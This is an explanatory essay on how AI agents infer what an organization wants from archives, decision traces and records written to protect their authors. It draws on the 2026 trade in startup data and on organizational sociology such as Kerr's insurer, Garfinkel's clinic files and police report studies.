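# Inferring What an Organization Wants from Records Written to Protect Their Authors

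## How AI agents learn what an organization wants from its records

A *record* is any document or log entry that an organization keeps about its own work, such as the tickets (entries in a tracking system for a request or a fault), minutes, messages, logs and reports that staff write. An organization's *archive* is all its stored records. AI agents now read archives alongside people. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as an inbox, a calendar or a customer database. Developers train agents on archives and also let them search archives while carrying out tasks.

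To handle a refund, an AI agent has to know which refunds the company would rather refuse, whose agreement it needs and how long a customer can reasonably wait. Companies write down only part of this as instructions, so the agent has to infer the rest from records of what people did and wrote before. Inferring what people or organizations want from evidence such as their choices, words and records is called *value learning*.

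Some of that evidence comes from people who were protecting themselves. Suppose a parent slips on the front steps of a school one winter, and the head teacher asks the caretaker for proof that somebody had checked for ice. From then on, the caretaker writes "front steps inspected at 7:40, no ice observed" in the site log every morning. Some mornings he has walked the steps with a bag of grit and on others he has looked out of the window, but he writes the same line because he wants proof in case somebody falls. This is a *protective record*, meaning one whose content is shaped by its author's wish to avoid blame, liability or a bad evaluation. A protective record can still be true, as this one is on most mornings.

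An agent that learned the caretaker's job from two hundred of these log entries would learn to write an entry at 7:40. The school wants people to get up the steps without falling, though the head teacher may want the entry as well. The agent treats the log as evidence of what the school wanted done each morning, but the caretaker wrote it in case he one day had to show what he had done. Sociologists met this difficulty long before AI researchers did, notably in Harold Garfinkel's 1960s study of a psychiatric clinic's files, but a sociologist can talk to the staff, while an agent often has only the file.

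Agents get records through training, live search, and stores of past decisions that serve as precedent. The difficulty takes a somewhat different form in each.

### Training on archives and simulated workplaces

In the simplest kind of training, a developer turns an archive into text and trains a model to predict what the staff wrote or did next. The Chinese business daily 科创板日报 gave an example in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). An IT ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers argue about the cause in Slack, the workplace chat program, somebody emails the solution, and the code-hosting service GitHub stores the change that fixed the problem. A developer can use the four records of this routine repair as a worked example of how people get from a complaint to a fix.

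Developers also use archives to build "reinforcement learning gyms". Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes these as simulated workplaces, built from real company data, where agents rehearse tasks such as planning a colleague's birthday celebration. The agent tries a task, a scoring rule grades the result, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* quotes Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company for agents to work in, as telling Forbes that accurate testing of models requires "the noise in the real-world environments", which invented offices lack.

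*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) describes in detail how to turn records, in this case files from the public web, into practice work. It defines a unit of work as a triple W = (q, F, R), where q is a request, F is a set of reference files and R is a rubric with dozens of criteria for marking the result. The system starts from an occupation, searches for real files that fit it, and writes companion documents, a request and a rubric around them. A separate agent then attempts the job. Wherever its work loses marks, the system assigns the fault to the agent, the rubric or the task, and rewrites the rubric and the task until neither is at fault. If the same criterion still fails after three rounds, the system discards the scenario and starts again.

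Zhu and Liu's team built 20,000 such units across 65 occupations and trained a mid-sized open model on another model's attempts at them. This raised the trained model's success rate on a set of tasks by bankers, consultants and lawyers from 13.4% to 25.2%. But the repair rule matters for value learning. When a criterion conflicts with the reference files, the system treats the criterion as defective. It never alters the original files, and none of its three fault labels covers a real file that misleads. Zhu and colleagues have a sound reason for this, since they want to stop the system from inventing facts. They describe the files as preserving the "constraints, and conventions of a job", which is a fair description of a budget template. But if the files included the caretaker's log, the agent would train on tasks that assume the school's steps were free of ice every day of the winter.

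### The market in company archives

Public files are a poor substitute for a company's internal records, and in 2026 a trade in those records developed. In April, SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub. It first offered source code, with email, Slack, Notion and Google Drive material in a trial version, and licensed both for model training and reinforcement learning. The reported sales figures appear to conflict. In its launch announcement, SimpleClosure reported nearly 100 participating companies and a success rate of a little over 20% for code sales, which would imply about 20 sales. Landymore, citing Forbes, reported nearly 100 completed deals over the previous year and more than $1 million recovered for founders. Gizmodo, also citing Forbes, put the payouts at $10,000 to $100,000 per company.

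The business grew quickly. By the time SimpleClosure published *What Your Assets Are Worth*, more than 350 companies had offered assets, including some still in operation. In October MIT Technology Review reported over 150 deals, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, got roughly $25,000 for the code of a crypto startup and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data.

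Larger archives draw higher offers. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, wrote to the chief executive of Warmly eight days after the startup announced its sale to HubSpot. 科创板日报 reported that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for chats, project records, files and meeting transcripts, and that the chief executive declined. In August Google outbid Mercor for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, paying $10 million for a collection that includes 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. Brokers have also started approaching other companies. According to Newsroom America's summary, *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), WIRED saw pitches with one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets. One person involved in the pitches expected such sales to become a more common source of company revenue than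 advertising.

Buyers say they want records that show work in progress. Labs have largely used up the public internet, and the finished documents there seldom show how anyone arrived at them. SimpleClosure finds that its customers increasingly ask for a project in sequence, from idea to decision to final output, across code, designs, tickets and chat. Nick Heiner, who leads work on gyms at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that varied and deep conversations matter more than the number of sources. He said one firm's chat history alone can sell for more than another firm's chat, email and calendars combined.

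According to Newsroom America's summary, no company has yet released a test comparing real archives with the alternatives, so these prices are based on expectation. Landymore asks whether the habits of a failed company are the best preparation for succeeding in business. A narrower worry for value learning is that a failing startup's last year probably produces more messages meant to reassure investors, and more accounts that carefully record who warned whom, than an ordinary year does. A buyer who values variety and depth of conversation has no particular reason to screen for such records.

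### What sellers remove before a sale

Most objections to this trade concern privacy, and sellers respond by removing personal information. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* says the company strips material including names, addresses, phone numbers and login credentials. Sellers also leave out sensitive employee, pay and health information. Google accepted stricter terms for the Spirit archive after the flight attendants' union sued and 121 federal lawmakers criticized the deal. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sale excludes medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor must review the remaining data after de-identification, and Google has promised not to try to re-identify anyone. A federal bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17.

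SimpleClosure's *Turn your startup assets into capital* promises de-identification "without reducing the value for AI training". That may hold for an agent learning to fix a login fault, but it is much less plausible for one learning what a company wanted, because judging a message requires knowing who wrote it and to whom. For example, "As I mentioned last week, I have concerns about the timeline" is casual conversation between two engineers, but if an engineer sends it to a director and copies the legal department, it is probably there to protect the engineer.

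How much of this survives anonymization depends on the method. If the seller replaces each name with a stable label and keeps job titles and recipient lists, a learner can still see that Person 12 writes stiffly to Person 3 and freely to everyone else. If the seller blanks the names out, the learner can still see the stiffness but can't tell what caused it. SimpleClosure's pages for buyers and sellers do not specify which method it uses. The traces that would let a learner reconstruct an author's position also help a curious buyer work out who the author was. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data company Protege, warned in Forbes that poor anonymization could expose the activities of individual people. Good anonymization may remove the clues the learner needs. A buyer who tried to work out which label belonged to a Spirit base manager would come close to doing what Google promised not to do.

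Disciplinary and safety records deserve protection on privacy grounds, but excluding both categories from an airline's archive also makes it look as if nobody there got into trouble. Disciplinary records show what the company punished, which is some of the best evidence of what it cared about, and safety records are where staff had most reason to choose their words carefully.

SimpleClosure lets sellers decide which records to include, so a founder can hold back a channel they don't want anyone to read. The archive as a whole then becomes something like a protective record. This problem may not arise for workers in Washington state, where a bill would prohibit the sale of even de-identified workplace records, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

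### Searching live documents at work

A trained agent still has no information about the particular company using it, so most workplace systems add retrieval. When a user gives the agent a task, the system searches the company's files for relevant passages and adds them to the request sent to the model. The model itself does not change. ArnoldIT's *Temptation Is Powerful* (2025), for instance, quotes an account of how Google's Gemini Deep Research can draw on a user's Gmail, Google Chat and Drive files to write a report.

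Retrieval avoids the problem of missing names. The records normally show senders, recipients, dates and copied-in managers, so an agent could in principle notice that someone wrote a message with an audience in mind. The search step makes this harder because it picks passages for their relevance to the task, and a passage about icy steps is relevant whether or not its author was protecting himself. The search may never find the complaint that started the caretaker's habit, which is perhaps a year older and in somebody else's inbox.

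Commercial restrictions also limit which records an agent can read. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack had stopped other software firms from searching or storing Slack messages, even with the customer's permission. An agent from one of those firms might find the formal ticket but miss the chat in which the engineers wrote more frankly about the fault.

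### Decision traces and context graphs

The newest approach starts from a complaint that ordinary business software stores outcomes but loses the reasons for them. In *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, a December 2025 essay setting out the investment firm Foundation Capital's thesis, Garg describes a support lead who checks how much a customer pays, sees two open complaints, reads a Slack thread about the customer leaving, and escalates the case. The ticket records only "escalated to Tier 3". Garg proposes that companies store *decision traces*, which are accounts of past decisions, the reasons for them and who approved them, so that agents can later use them as precedent. Traces linked across customers, policies and time form a *context graph*.

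In Garg's example of a contract renewal, an agent proposes a 20% discount, although policy caps discounts at 10% unless someone approves an exception for poor service. The agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint in which the customer threatens to cancel, and an earlier thread where a vice-president approved a similar exception. It sends the case to the finance department, which approves the discount. Today the customer database would record only the 20% discount. With a context graph, the company also keeps the evidence, the rule and the approval, and each automated decision adds another trace that the next agent with a similar customer can look up.

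Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* disputes how new this is. Companies have kept partial maps of their systems and decisions for decades, and the software firm Atlassian already extracts motivations from tickets in Jira, its tracking system. Forrester's more serious objection is that traces are easy to store but hard to keep accurate. Without people to maintain the graph, agents will learn from precedents that no longer apply. Many of the most important decisions, such as credit overrides and pricing exceptions, also leave no trace because people make them in phone calls and hallways.

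Even a complete and current trace may not show why someone wanted a decision. In the renewal case, policy allows a bigger discount only for poor service, so anyone who wants one has to cite poor service. The outages were real, but the trace would look the same whether they drove the decision or a sales manager needed the renewal before the end of the quarter and used them as the argument finance would accept. Garg writes that a context graph explains "why it was allowed to happen". The phrase is exact, perhaps more than intended, because the reason that gets a decision past an approver can differ from the reason anyone wanted it. The maintenance Forrester recommends would not catch the difference, since the trace accurately records what finance saw. Once later agents cite the trace, an argument that worked once starts to function as company policy.

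Traces leave less room for hindsight than a report written a month later, because they record what information was available at the moment of decision, before anyone knew how things would turn out. But people adjust what they write to new readers. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes staff under increasing pressure to communicate in ways that AI can harvest. A caretaker who learns that the head teacher can ask an agent how often the 7:40 line was missing has one more reason to write it every morning.

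## Deciding whose wants count as the organization's

When an agent studies the caretaker's log to learn what the school wants, its conclusion can be right or wrong only if some fact about the school determines the answer. In any organization, several facts could do this, and they often support different answers, so the agent's developer has to choose one before the agent starts inferring. More records will not settle that choice, because they only make the agent surer about whatever its developer told it to look for.

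The wants that might count as the organization's can differ widely, as they did at a health insurer described in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). One division paid surgical claims and tried to measure its clerks' accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Patients complained loudly when they got too little but often kept quiet when they got too much. A doctor's statement often fitted two operations with different benefits, and a clerk who wrote to ask which one was performed risked missing the firm's standard for the share of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

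Suppose an agent takes over one of these desks and receives a statement that fits two operations, one with a benefit of $2,000 and the other with a benefit of $3,000. What the agent should do depends on which target its developer chose.

### Four possible targets

*Stated goals* are the aims an organization declares in its policies, plans and public documents. The insurer had standards for both accuracy and speed, but neither standard specified which came first. An agent that put accuracy first would write to the doctor, while one that put speed first would pay something today.

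The sociologist Charles Perrow separated official goals from operative ones in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), and Kerr quotes his remark that official goals are "purposely vague and general" and are not ranked. Vagueness helps an organization win acceptance from everyone it depends on. OpenStax's *Goals or Outcome Statements*, part of a management textbook, gives the example of a university that aims to be "the school of first choice", which no student, donor or professor is likely to oppose. Still, someone with authority approved the stated goals, and customers and staff can hold the organization to them. If an insurer promised accurate payment, a patient who is paid too little has a fair complaint, even if the promise was only for show.

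An *operative goal* is an aim that the organization's actual decisions, spending and sanctions serve. At the insurer, those decisions, spending and sanctions favored quiet policyholders and quick payment, so an agent pursuing operative goals would pay $3,000 at once, as the experienced clerks did. The case for operative goals is that they predict what the organization will reward and ignore. An agent that disregards them may keep producing work that nobody there needs.

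But rewards can be a bad guide to what anybody wanted. The insurer gave its outstanding clerks a 5% raise and nearly everyone else 4%. Clerks whose negligence might have got them fired elsewhere received 3%. But a clerk who was absent or late three times within six months got no raise. An agent that inferred the firm's aims from these sanctions would conclude that the division's main aim was attendance and punctuality. Kerr attributes most such cases to folly, where managers reward one thing while sincerely hoping for another. He also allows for hypocrisy, where managers do want the behavior they reward but claim not to. Folly and hypocrisy can leave identical pay records. Starbuck (1983) argues in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organizations mostly act without reflection and justify their actions afterwards. If so, some regular patterns in an archive have no aim behind them.

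Operative goals also change when different people gain power. Perrow traces these goals to an organization's power structure, and that structure to its main tasks, such as raising capital, gaining legitimacy, finding skills and coordinating the work. A hospital that badly needs money may follow its donors' preferences for some years, and later, when surgeons are scarce, follow the surgeons' preferences. An agent trained on records from both periods could learn a mix of goals that nobody at the hospital ever pursued.

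The developer could instead aim for what the organization's leaders would endorse if asked. Leaders can settle the conflict between accuracy and speed that the documents leave open. The insurer's claims director would presumably say that clerks should find out which operation took place, and the agent would then write to the doctor. But people asked how they would act usually describe the principles they profess, according to an account of the organizational theorist Chris Argyris's work that Taylor (2005) quotes in *Espoused mission vs. mission-in-use*. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, that norms which are hard to put into words guide most social behavior, and that people can enforce a norm consistently and still struggle to explain why. A director might endorse accuracy when asked and later reprimand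 a clerk whose letters to doctors had spoiled the two-day figure.

A better question would include how much the overpayments cost and how many claims the letters would delay. The director's choice between the overpayments and the delays would be more informative than a general endorsement of accuracy, but the director may not want to give that answer in writing.

The remaining candidate is law and charter. A charter is the founding document that sets out an organization's purposes and who may decide for it. If the insurance contract fixes a benefit for each operation, the agent has to find out which operation took place and pay for that one. This target doesn't depend on how candid the managers are, and it protects people outside the company. But law mostly rules options out, and it seldom determines how much a company should spend on catching a $1,000 error. An agent that searches the archive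 for what the law required will also find many records written to show that their authors had complied, and these are some of the most protective records in the company.

### Why paper and practice differ

Argyris and his colleague Donald Schön provide terms for the difference between the insurer's standards and its clerks' habits. In *Organizational Learning II* (1996), they define a theory of action as a rule of the form "in situation S, to get consequence C, do A", together with the values that make C desirable and the assumptions that make A seem likely to work. People put forward an *espoused theory* to explain or justify what they do. The theory implicit in what they actually do is their *theory-in-use*, which an observer has to construct from their conduct.

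Several theories-in-use can fit the same conduct. When a statement fits two operations, the insurer's clerks pay the larger benefit, but their aim could be to meet the two-day standard or to avoid a letter of complaint. An observer could test this on claims where a phone call to the doctor's office would settle the matter within the hour. Clerks who normally overpay because they have no time to ask would be expected to call, while clerks who overpay because nobody complains about getting too much money would have no reason to.

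Argyris and Schön observe that policy statements, job descriptions and organization charts often contain espoused theories that conflict with practice. Staff may leave the theory they actually follow unspoken because they can't describe their own know-how, or because pointing out the conflict would threaten or embarrass someone. If they are avoiding threat or embarrassment, the archive may contain very little about the conflict, even when many people know about it. Argyris and Schön mention organizations that persist in projects every member recognizes as foolhardy, because the mistake has become "too big to admit".

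Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why organizations tolerate such gaps for decades. Organizations adopt much of their formal structure (the offices, programs, policies and goals that exist on paper) because regulators, courts, professions and the public expect a proper organization to have it. Having it brings legitimacy and money whether or not it helps with the work. But following it closely can be expensive, as when a bus company has to serve required routes that hardly anyone rides.

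So organizations *decouple* their formal structure from the work. They keep the official rules, let staff sort out practical problems informally, and inspect as little as they can. Meyer and Rowan say that tight control in such an organization merely "makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Even missing data can be part of the arrangement, as in the hospitals they describe that try to ignore cure rates and the schools that play down measures of achievement. They call formal structure a ceremony, but they do not regard it as fraud, since the confidence it creates may help staff do their best under rules that do not fit the work.

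How closely practice matches the written records varies between organizations. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, and can take legal action over a bad one far more easily than over a bad high school graduate. An agent should therefore expect the records to match practice more closely in a car factory than in a school.

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, adds that talk, decisions and products can each satisfy a different audience. He calls this organizational hypocrisy and describes a Swedish city whose voters wanted many large investments when it could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school first, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last, above only a project they had formally approved before the vote.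 A month later they passed a budget that included neither project, but did include two from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. Over the following year, the city built only one of the four, a new town hall.

An agent that had learned the city's priorities from the campaign would have started planning a school. One that learned them from the formal approval would have prepared the project at the bottom of the list, and one that learned them from the budget would have expected four projects. All of these records were accurate about what people had said or decided. Brunsson reads the sequence as a way of supporting many interests with very little money. The politicians may simply have changed their minds, and the sequence alone can't rule that out. But his reading doesn't require anyone to have planned the sequence, because separate groups, each speaking for its own interest, can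 produce the same result.

Brunsson suggests that talking in favor of one side makes it easier for an organization to act in favor of the other, because the talk helps keep the disappointed side's support. He cites research by Rombach on Swedish municipalities, which discussed plans for greater efficiency, carried none of them out, and raised taxes and services instead. If he is right, an organization that mentions an aim more often can be less likely to pursue it when the subject is controversial, which is the opposite of what a value learner usually assumes.

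An organization may intend its practice to differ from its written rules, and an agent that treats the difference as an error can do damage by changing either one. Suppose a school's official curriculum suits its pupils badly, and the head lets teachers depart from it. If an agent enforces the curriculum, the lessons get worse, and if it rewrites the official document to match the lessons, the school may lose its public funding. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, makes the related point that in companies adopting AI, everyday practice only partly follows management's rules, and staff keep to their own conventions because these have solved coordination problems.

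Many gaps are mistakes. Nobody at the insurer seems to have decided that overpaying was a good idea. One clue that a gap is more than a mistake is that somebody knew about it, could easily have closed it, and left it open. But that person may have been too busy, or too embarrassed to raise it.

### The firm as a coalition

All this assumes that an organization has a real aim behind its talk. Richard Cyert and James March denied that it does in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their central claim: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". Cyert and March saw a business as a coalition whose members want different things and never fully resolve their conflicts. An executive holds the coalition together like a political broker, and commitments about policy are among the main things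 the executive can offer. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting.

On this view, organizations adopt many policies in exchange for some group's support. Suppose the insurer's finance department agreed to fund the claims division only if it measured accuracy, and the sales department agreed to support it only if claims went out within two days. Each standard would then have a department that sincerely wanted it. The company never had to choose between them because the clerks dealt with the conflict one claim at a time. An agent that asks which standard the company really wants will find no answer, because there isn't one. If it compromises between the two, it follows a policy that nobody bargained for. If it consistently favors accuracy, it takes finance's side in a dispute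 that the executives had deliberately left unresolved.

There is still a lot to learn about such a company, including who received which commitment and who would withdraw their support if that commitment lapsed. But these are facts about a bargain, and a system that models the company as a single person with one set of preferences cannot represent them.

### Group judgments and the discursive dilemma

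The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reply that a group whose members disagree can still have judgments of its own if it has a procedure for forming them. In *Collective Wisdom*, List contrasts a random crowd of pedestrians, which has no such procedure, with expert panels and courts with several judges, which have one. A court delivers a judgment even when its judges are divided. Argyris and Schön similarly hold that, to become an organization, a crowd of protesting students needs agreed ways of deciding, people with authority to act for it, and a boundary between members and everyone else.

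If this is right, an agent can look for what the group decided through its own procedure, whether or not the members share a goal. But a sensible procedure can produce contradictory judgments. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) illustrates this with three employees who vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. The same problem can arise among three managers at the insurer. They agree to write to doctors about ambiguous claims if, and only if, overpayments are a serious cost and letters would prevent most of them.

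| | Are overpayments a serious cost? | Would letters prevent most of them? | Should clerks write to doctors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Yes | No | No |
| Sales manager | No | Yes | No |
| Claims manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent. The finance manager thinks the letters would fail, and the sales manager thinks they would work but that the problem is too small to bother with. Yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion, because only one manager accepts both premises.

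Suppose the committee's secretary records only the reasons the managers agreed on, that overpayments are a serious cost and that letters would prevent most of them. An agent that reads these minutes will start writing to doctors. If the secretary records only the outcome, that the managers rejected the proposal, the agent will go on paying the larger benefit. Both sets of minutes are accurate, but they imply opposite policies. If the secretary records everything, the minutes look as if somebody made a mistake or acted in bad faith, although nobody did.

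Pettit describes two ways to resolve this. A chair can hold a vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results, in which case the insurer sends letters that two of its three managers oppose. Or the managers can vote directly on the conclusion, in which case the insurer acts against reasons it has accepted. The group can also revise a premise to fit the outcome it prefers. Minutes written after such a revision would look orderly, and an agent reading them would have no hint that the group had chosen the outcome before the reasons.

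A group can also support a policy when most of its members reject each reason for it. In another of Pettit's examples, employees will introduce a time clock if it would either raise productivity or reassure everyone that their colleagues are doing their share. One employee believes only the first, one believes only the second, and one believes neither. Two of the three therefore want the clock, although only one accepts each reason. An agent that checked the policy against the group's recorded reasons would find it pointless and might recommend scrapping it.

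A better voting rule does not remove the difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) describe the dilemma as an instance of a general impossibility theorem they proved in 2002. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives all members equal weight, and treats every question the same way. Voting on the premises avoids this result only because it treats the conclusion differently from the premises.

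An agent therefore needs to know which vote counts. Besides setting limits, the charter can specify who decides and how. If the insurer's rules make the vote on the proposal binding, the company has decided against the letters, and the managers' majority views on the premises are background. This answers Cyert and March wherever an authorized body has reached a decision. It doesn't help much with the clerks' rule about paying when in doubt, which never came before a committee. Much ordinary work doesn't either, and for that work the coalition view still seems more accurate.

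### When the operative goal is unlawful

Kerr's insurer overpaid, mostly at its own expense. Suppose that clerks at another company notice that elderly patients seldom question a payment, and start giving them the smaller benefit even when the doctor's statement clearly supports the larger one. No manager puts this in writing, but the clerks who do it get the best raises, and a clerk who asks about it soon moves to another desk. An agent that is good at finding operative goals will correctly infer that the company's decisions serve to underpay people who won't complain.

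The inference establishes what the managers' decisions serve, but not whether they had any right to make them, so it does not give the agent permission to help. An agent acts for the insurer because people with authority gave it work to do, and their authority comes from the company's charter and the law. The company never had permission to cheat policyholders, so they cannot pass that permission on to the agent. Under the theory of group agency, a unanimous vote to underpay the elderly, properly recorded in the minutes, would be the company's own decision, but the agent should still refuse to carry it out.

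Argyris and Schön argue that when an organization learns to do something better, whether the improvement is good depends on what it is for. They write that this question matters most where members are "eager or unthinkingly compliant participants", and they give the example of Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy, which became more efficient at sending people to the gas chambers. A fraud that depends on clerks is fragile because some will refuse to take part and others will disclose it. An agent that serves whatever aim it infers would remove that obstacle to fraud.

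A gap between paper and practice may be policy, as with the school's curriculum, but whether an agent should respect it depends on who is entitled to waive the rule. The insurer can relax its two-day standard, which it set for its own purposes, but only the patient can give up the money the insurer owes under a contract, because that money belongs to the patient. Rules such as an official curriculum are harder to classify, because the government sets them and its inspectors may have ignored violations for years. An agent has reason to be more careful with these rules than with a company's own standards, and to ask a person when the stakes are high.

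The agent should also be slow to accuse anyone. A company that measures accuracy by counting complaints will tend to drift toward underpaying people who never complain, even if no manager intends it, and its payment records could look much like those of deliberate fraud. Investigators would need to know which it was, but the agent can pay the patient the correct benefit without knowing.

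## Finding out whom a record was written to satisfy

After a developer has chosen whose wants an agent should serve, the agent has to learn those wants from records that people wrote for other readers. The caretaker writes his 7:40 entry for whoever asks questions after a fall. Doctors and police officers also write partly for people who may later judge them, and sociologists have studied how this affects what goes into a file. Their findings suggest questions an agent can ask about a record before treating it as evidence.

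### A psychiatric clinic's files

In the 1960s, two sociologists tried to learn from a clinic's files, much as an agent might, what criteria the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, used to choose people for treatment. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German translation of a 1967 chapter Garfinkel wrote with Egon Bittner, describes what went wrong. The two had planned to trace all applicants from first contact through intake to treatment and see who dropped out at each stage.

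The clinic opened its files without difficulty. The researchers added a form to each folder for staff to log their dealings with the patient, and expected a closely supervised team to copy out the facts. After a first attempt, they decided the job needed research assistants with sociology degrees. They allowed these assistants to draw inferences and urged them to search hard. Many answers were still missing, as these figures for 661 cases show.

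| Item | Found directly | Inferred | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Patient's age | 91.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Patient's occupation | 39.0% | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Reason for not accepting a patient | 71.4% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Patient's motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% |
| Whether the intake conference was planned or improvised | 9.6% | 45.8% | 44.6% |

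The researchers had 47 items about patients' dealings with staff. They got answers to 18 of them in 90% of cases, and to another 20 in at most 30%. They gave up on some questions, including how many appointments a patient missed and why treatment ended.

The folders were much better at showing which clinician had seen a patient than why the clinic had decided as it did. An agent trying to learn what the clinic looked for in a patient would have the same trouble and might not notice. If it just looked for patterns in the folders, it could conclude that the clinic selected people largely by sex and age, because those were the facts the folders nearly always included.

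Part of the explanation is that some facts take longer to collect. Staff can note a patient's sex at a glance, while a job history takes up interview time. But Garfinkel thinks the clinic could not solve the problem by hiring more clerks, because staff had to collect facts for future purposes that nobody could specify, some of which might turn out to be ominous. They couldn't predict when somebody would use a folder to review their work, and they knew that candor could damage a career. Such pressures encourage informal ways of reporting that leave people free for their other duties and keep management conveniently misinformed.

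Conscientious staff had trouble too. A clinician who thinks neither "yes" nor "no" fits a case can write a note in the margin, but the same difficulty comes up in many other boxes and cases. Most will tick a box and move on, which distorts the record even though they mean to help. Small changes in the clinic's procedures could also change what a term meant while the printed form stayed the same. An agent trained on ten years of these forms would probably treat each box as one consistent measurement.

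Other clinics had the same gaps in their records, and the gaps persisted despite attempts to close them. Garfinkel therefore considers carelessness the least interesting explanation for them. He calls the difficulties "normal, natural" because they arise when staff do what they regard as their job.

### Two ways to read the same folder

Garfinkel found that he could read a clinic's folders as statistical records or as something closer to contracts. His model of a statistical record is the account of a loan repaid in instalments. Fixed rules determine what goes into it, and anyone who knows the rules can read it as well as the borrower can. If the balance does not match the payments, an entry is missing. By this standard, the folders were so poor that he wondered why staff kept them so diligently.

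The records made more sense as material the clinic could use, if needed, to show that it had done its duty. A psychiatric patient entrusts himself to the doctor rather than negotiating the terms of treatment as a customer would, and the clinic takes on an obligation to treat him properly. Staff therefore collect papers that someone could later assemble into an account of proper treatment, as a lawyer assembles a case.

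Suppose the clinic turns a man away, he harms himself a month later, and his family complains. A typical folder lets the clinic show that a named clinician interviewed him, made a diagnosis and referred him elsewhere. His occupation would add little to this defense, and a frank note that the clinician had found him tiresome would damage it. A folder that omits both can therefore be quite good for answering the family, even if it is bad for research.

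Gaps and repetitions have no fixed meaning in a folder of this kind. An entry that repeats an earlier one may be a duplicate, or it may have been added to confirm the first. Readers can't tell what is missing until they know what case they are trying to make.

Garfinkel claims that when people decide what a folder must contain, the need to show proper care comes first, and researchers have to work with the result. He does not claim that the folders describe only what ought to have happened, or that staff usually read them with a complaint in mind. The figures fit his explanation but do not prove it. The effort of recording could by itself explain why the folders included sex but not job histories. It explains less well why they named the intake clinician but seldom showed whether anyone had planned the intake conference, since either takes only a few words to record. However, the clinician's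 signature may have supplied the name without any extra work.

Professional guidance now says openly that records are kept partly to protect their authors. *Appendix 3*, a hospital records standard circulated by Medical Protection, which defends doctors against complaints, includes "demonstrating that the practitioner's duty of care has been fulfilled" among the reasons for keeping a record. An agent reading files that follow this standard can therefore know that they were written partly for someone who might later judge the practitioner's care.

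### The rhetoric of records

Police officers write for more hostile readers than most clinicians do. *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'* (Trace, 2002) reviews research on police records and quotes a scene from John Van Maanen's fieldwork. An officer called Barnes filled out the reports on an incident. His sergeant handed them back, saying that Barnes had better claim that a kick in the face came before the patrol wagon, or he would get a brutality complaint. After some discussion and two rewrites, Barnes had a report that the sergeant said "covered their asses".

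Van Maanen and Brian Pentland studied auditors as well as police. They distinguish a record's technical uses, such as helping someone remember or decide, from its rhetorical use, persuading an audience that people did the work properly. In their view, the rhetorical use generally matters more to members of the organization. Officers learn stock phrases and useful precedents through training and experience. An agent trained on their reports would learn the phrases too, and could write a fluent account of a proper arrest while knowing very little about how these officers arrest people.

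Nancy Cochran, Andrew Gordon and Merton Krause, whose work Trace also reviews, argue that even before an event happens, record keepers have plans and assumptions that influence what they will write. They can act on these because most categories are too ambiguous for anyone to physically check an entry, and because they can often choose whether to make one. A parole officer, for example, could start a record to threaten a parolee, to get rid of a troublesome one, or to protect himself from a supervisor.

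Albert Meehan found that police wrote quite differently for different readers. In one American suburb, the community wanted to protect its children's reputations and pressed the police not to arrest them, so officers watched them instead and kept notes on small cards. Arrest reports could end up in court, so officers wrote them to show that they had acted as a court would expect. The cards stayed inside the department and could contain anything an officer wanted, though they were often too cryptic for anyone who didn't know the work. Trace reports Meehan's conclusion that towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile misbehavior could have very different official crime rates. An agent that had only the arrest reports would wrongly infer that this suburb's teenagers were unusually well behaved.

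Records can become inaccurate without anybody lying. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) describes hospital files that become tidier through small steps that each seem ordinary at the time. When a patient has been on the ward for several days, a nurse may copy yesterday's blood pressure into today's column instead of measuring it. Junior doctors often ask nurses what to prescribe while filling in an order form that makes it look as if the doctor had told the nurse. An agent that learned from the order forms would underestimate what the nurses know, and might ask the doctor about a prescription when the nurse knew more.

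### Exposure and blame avoidance

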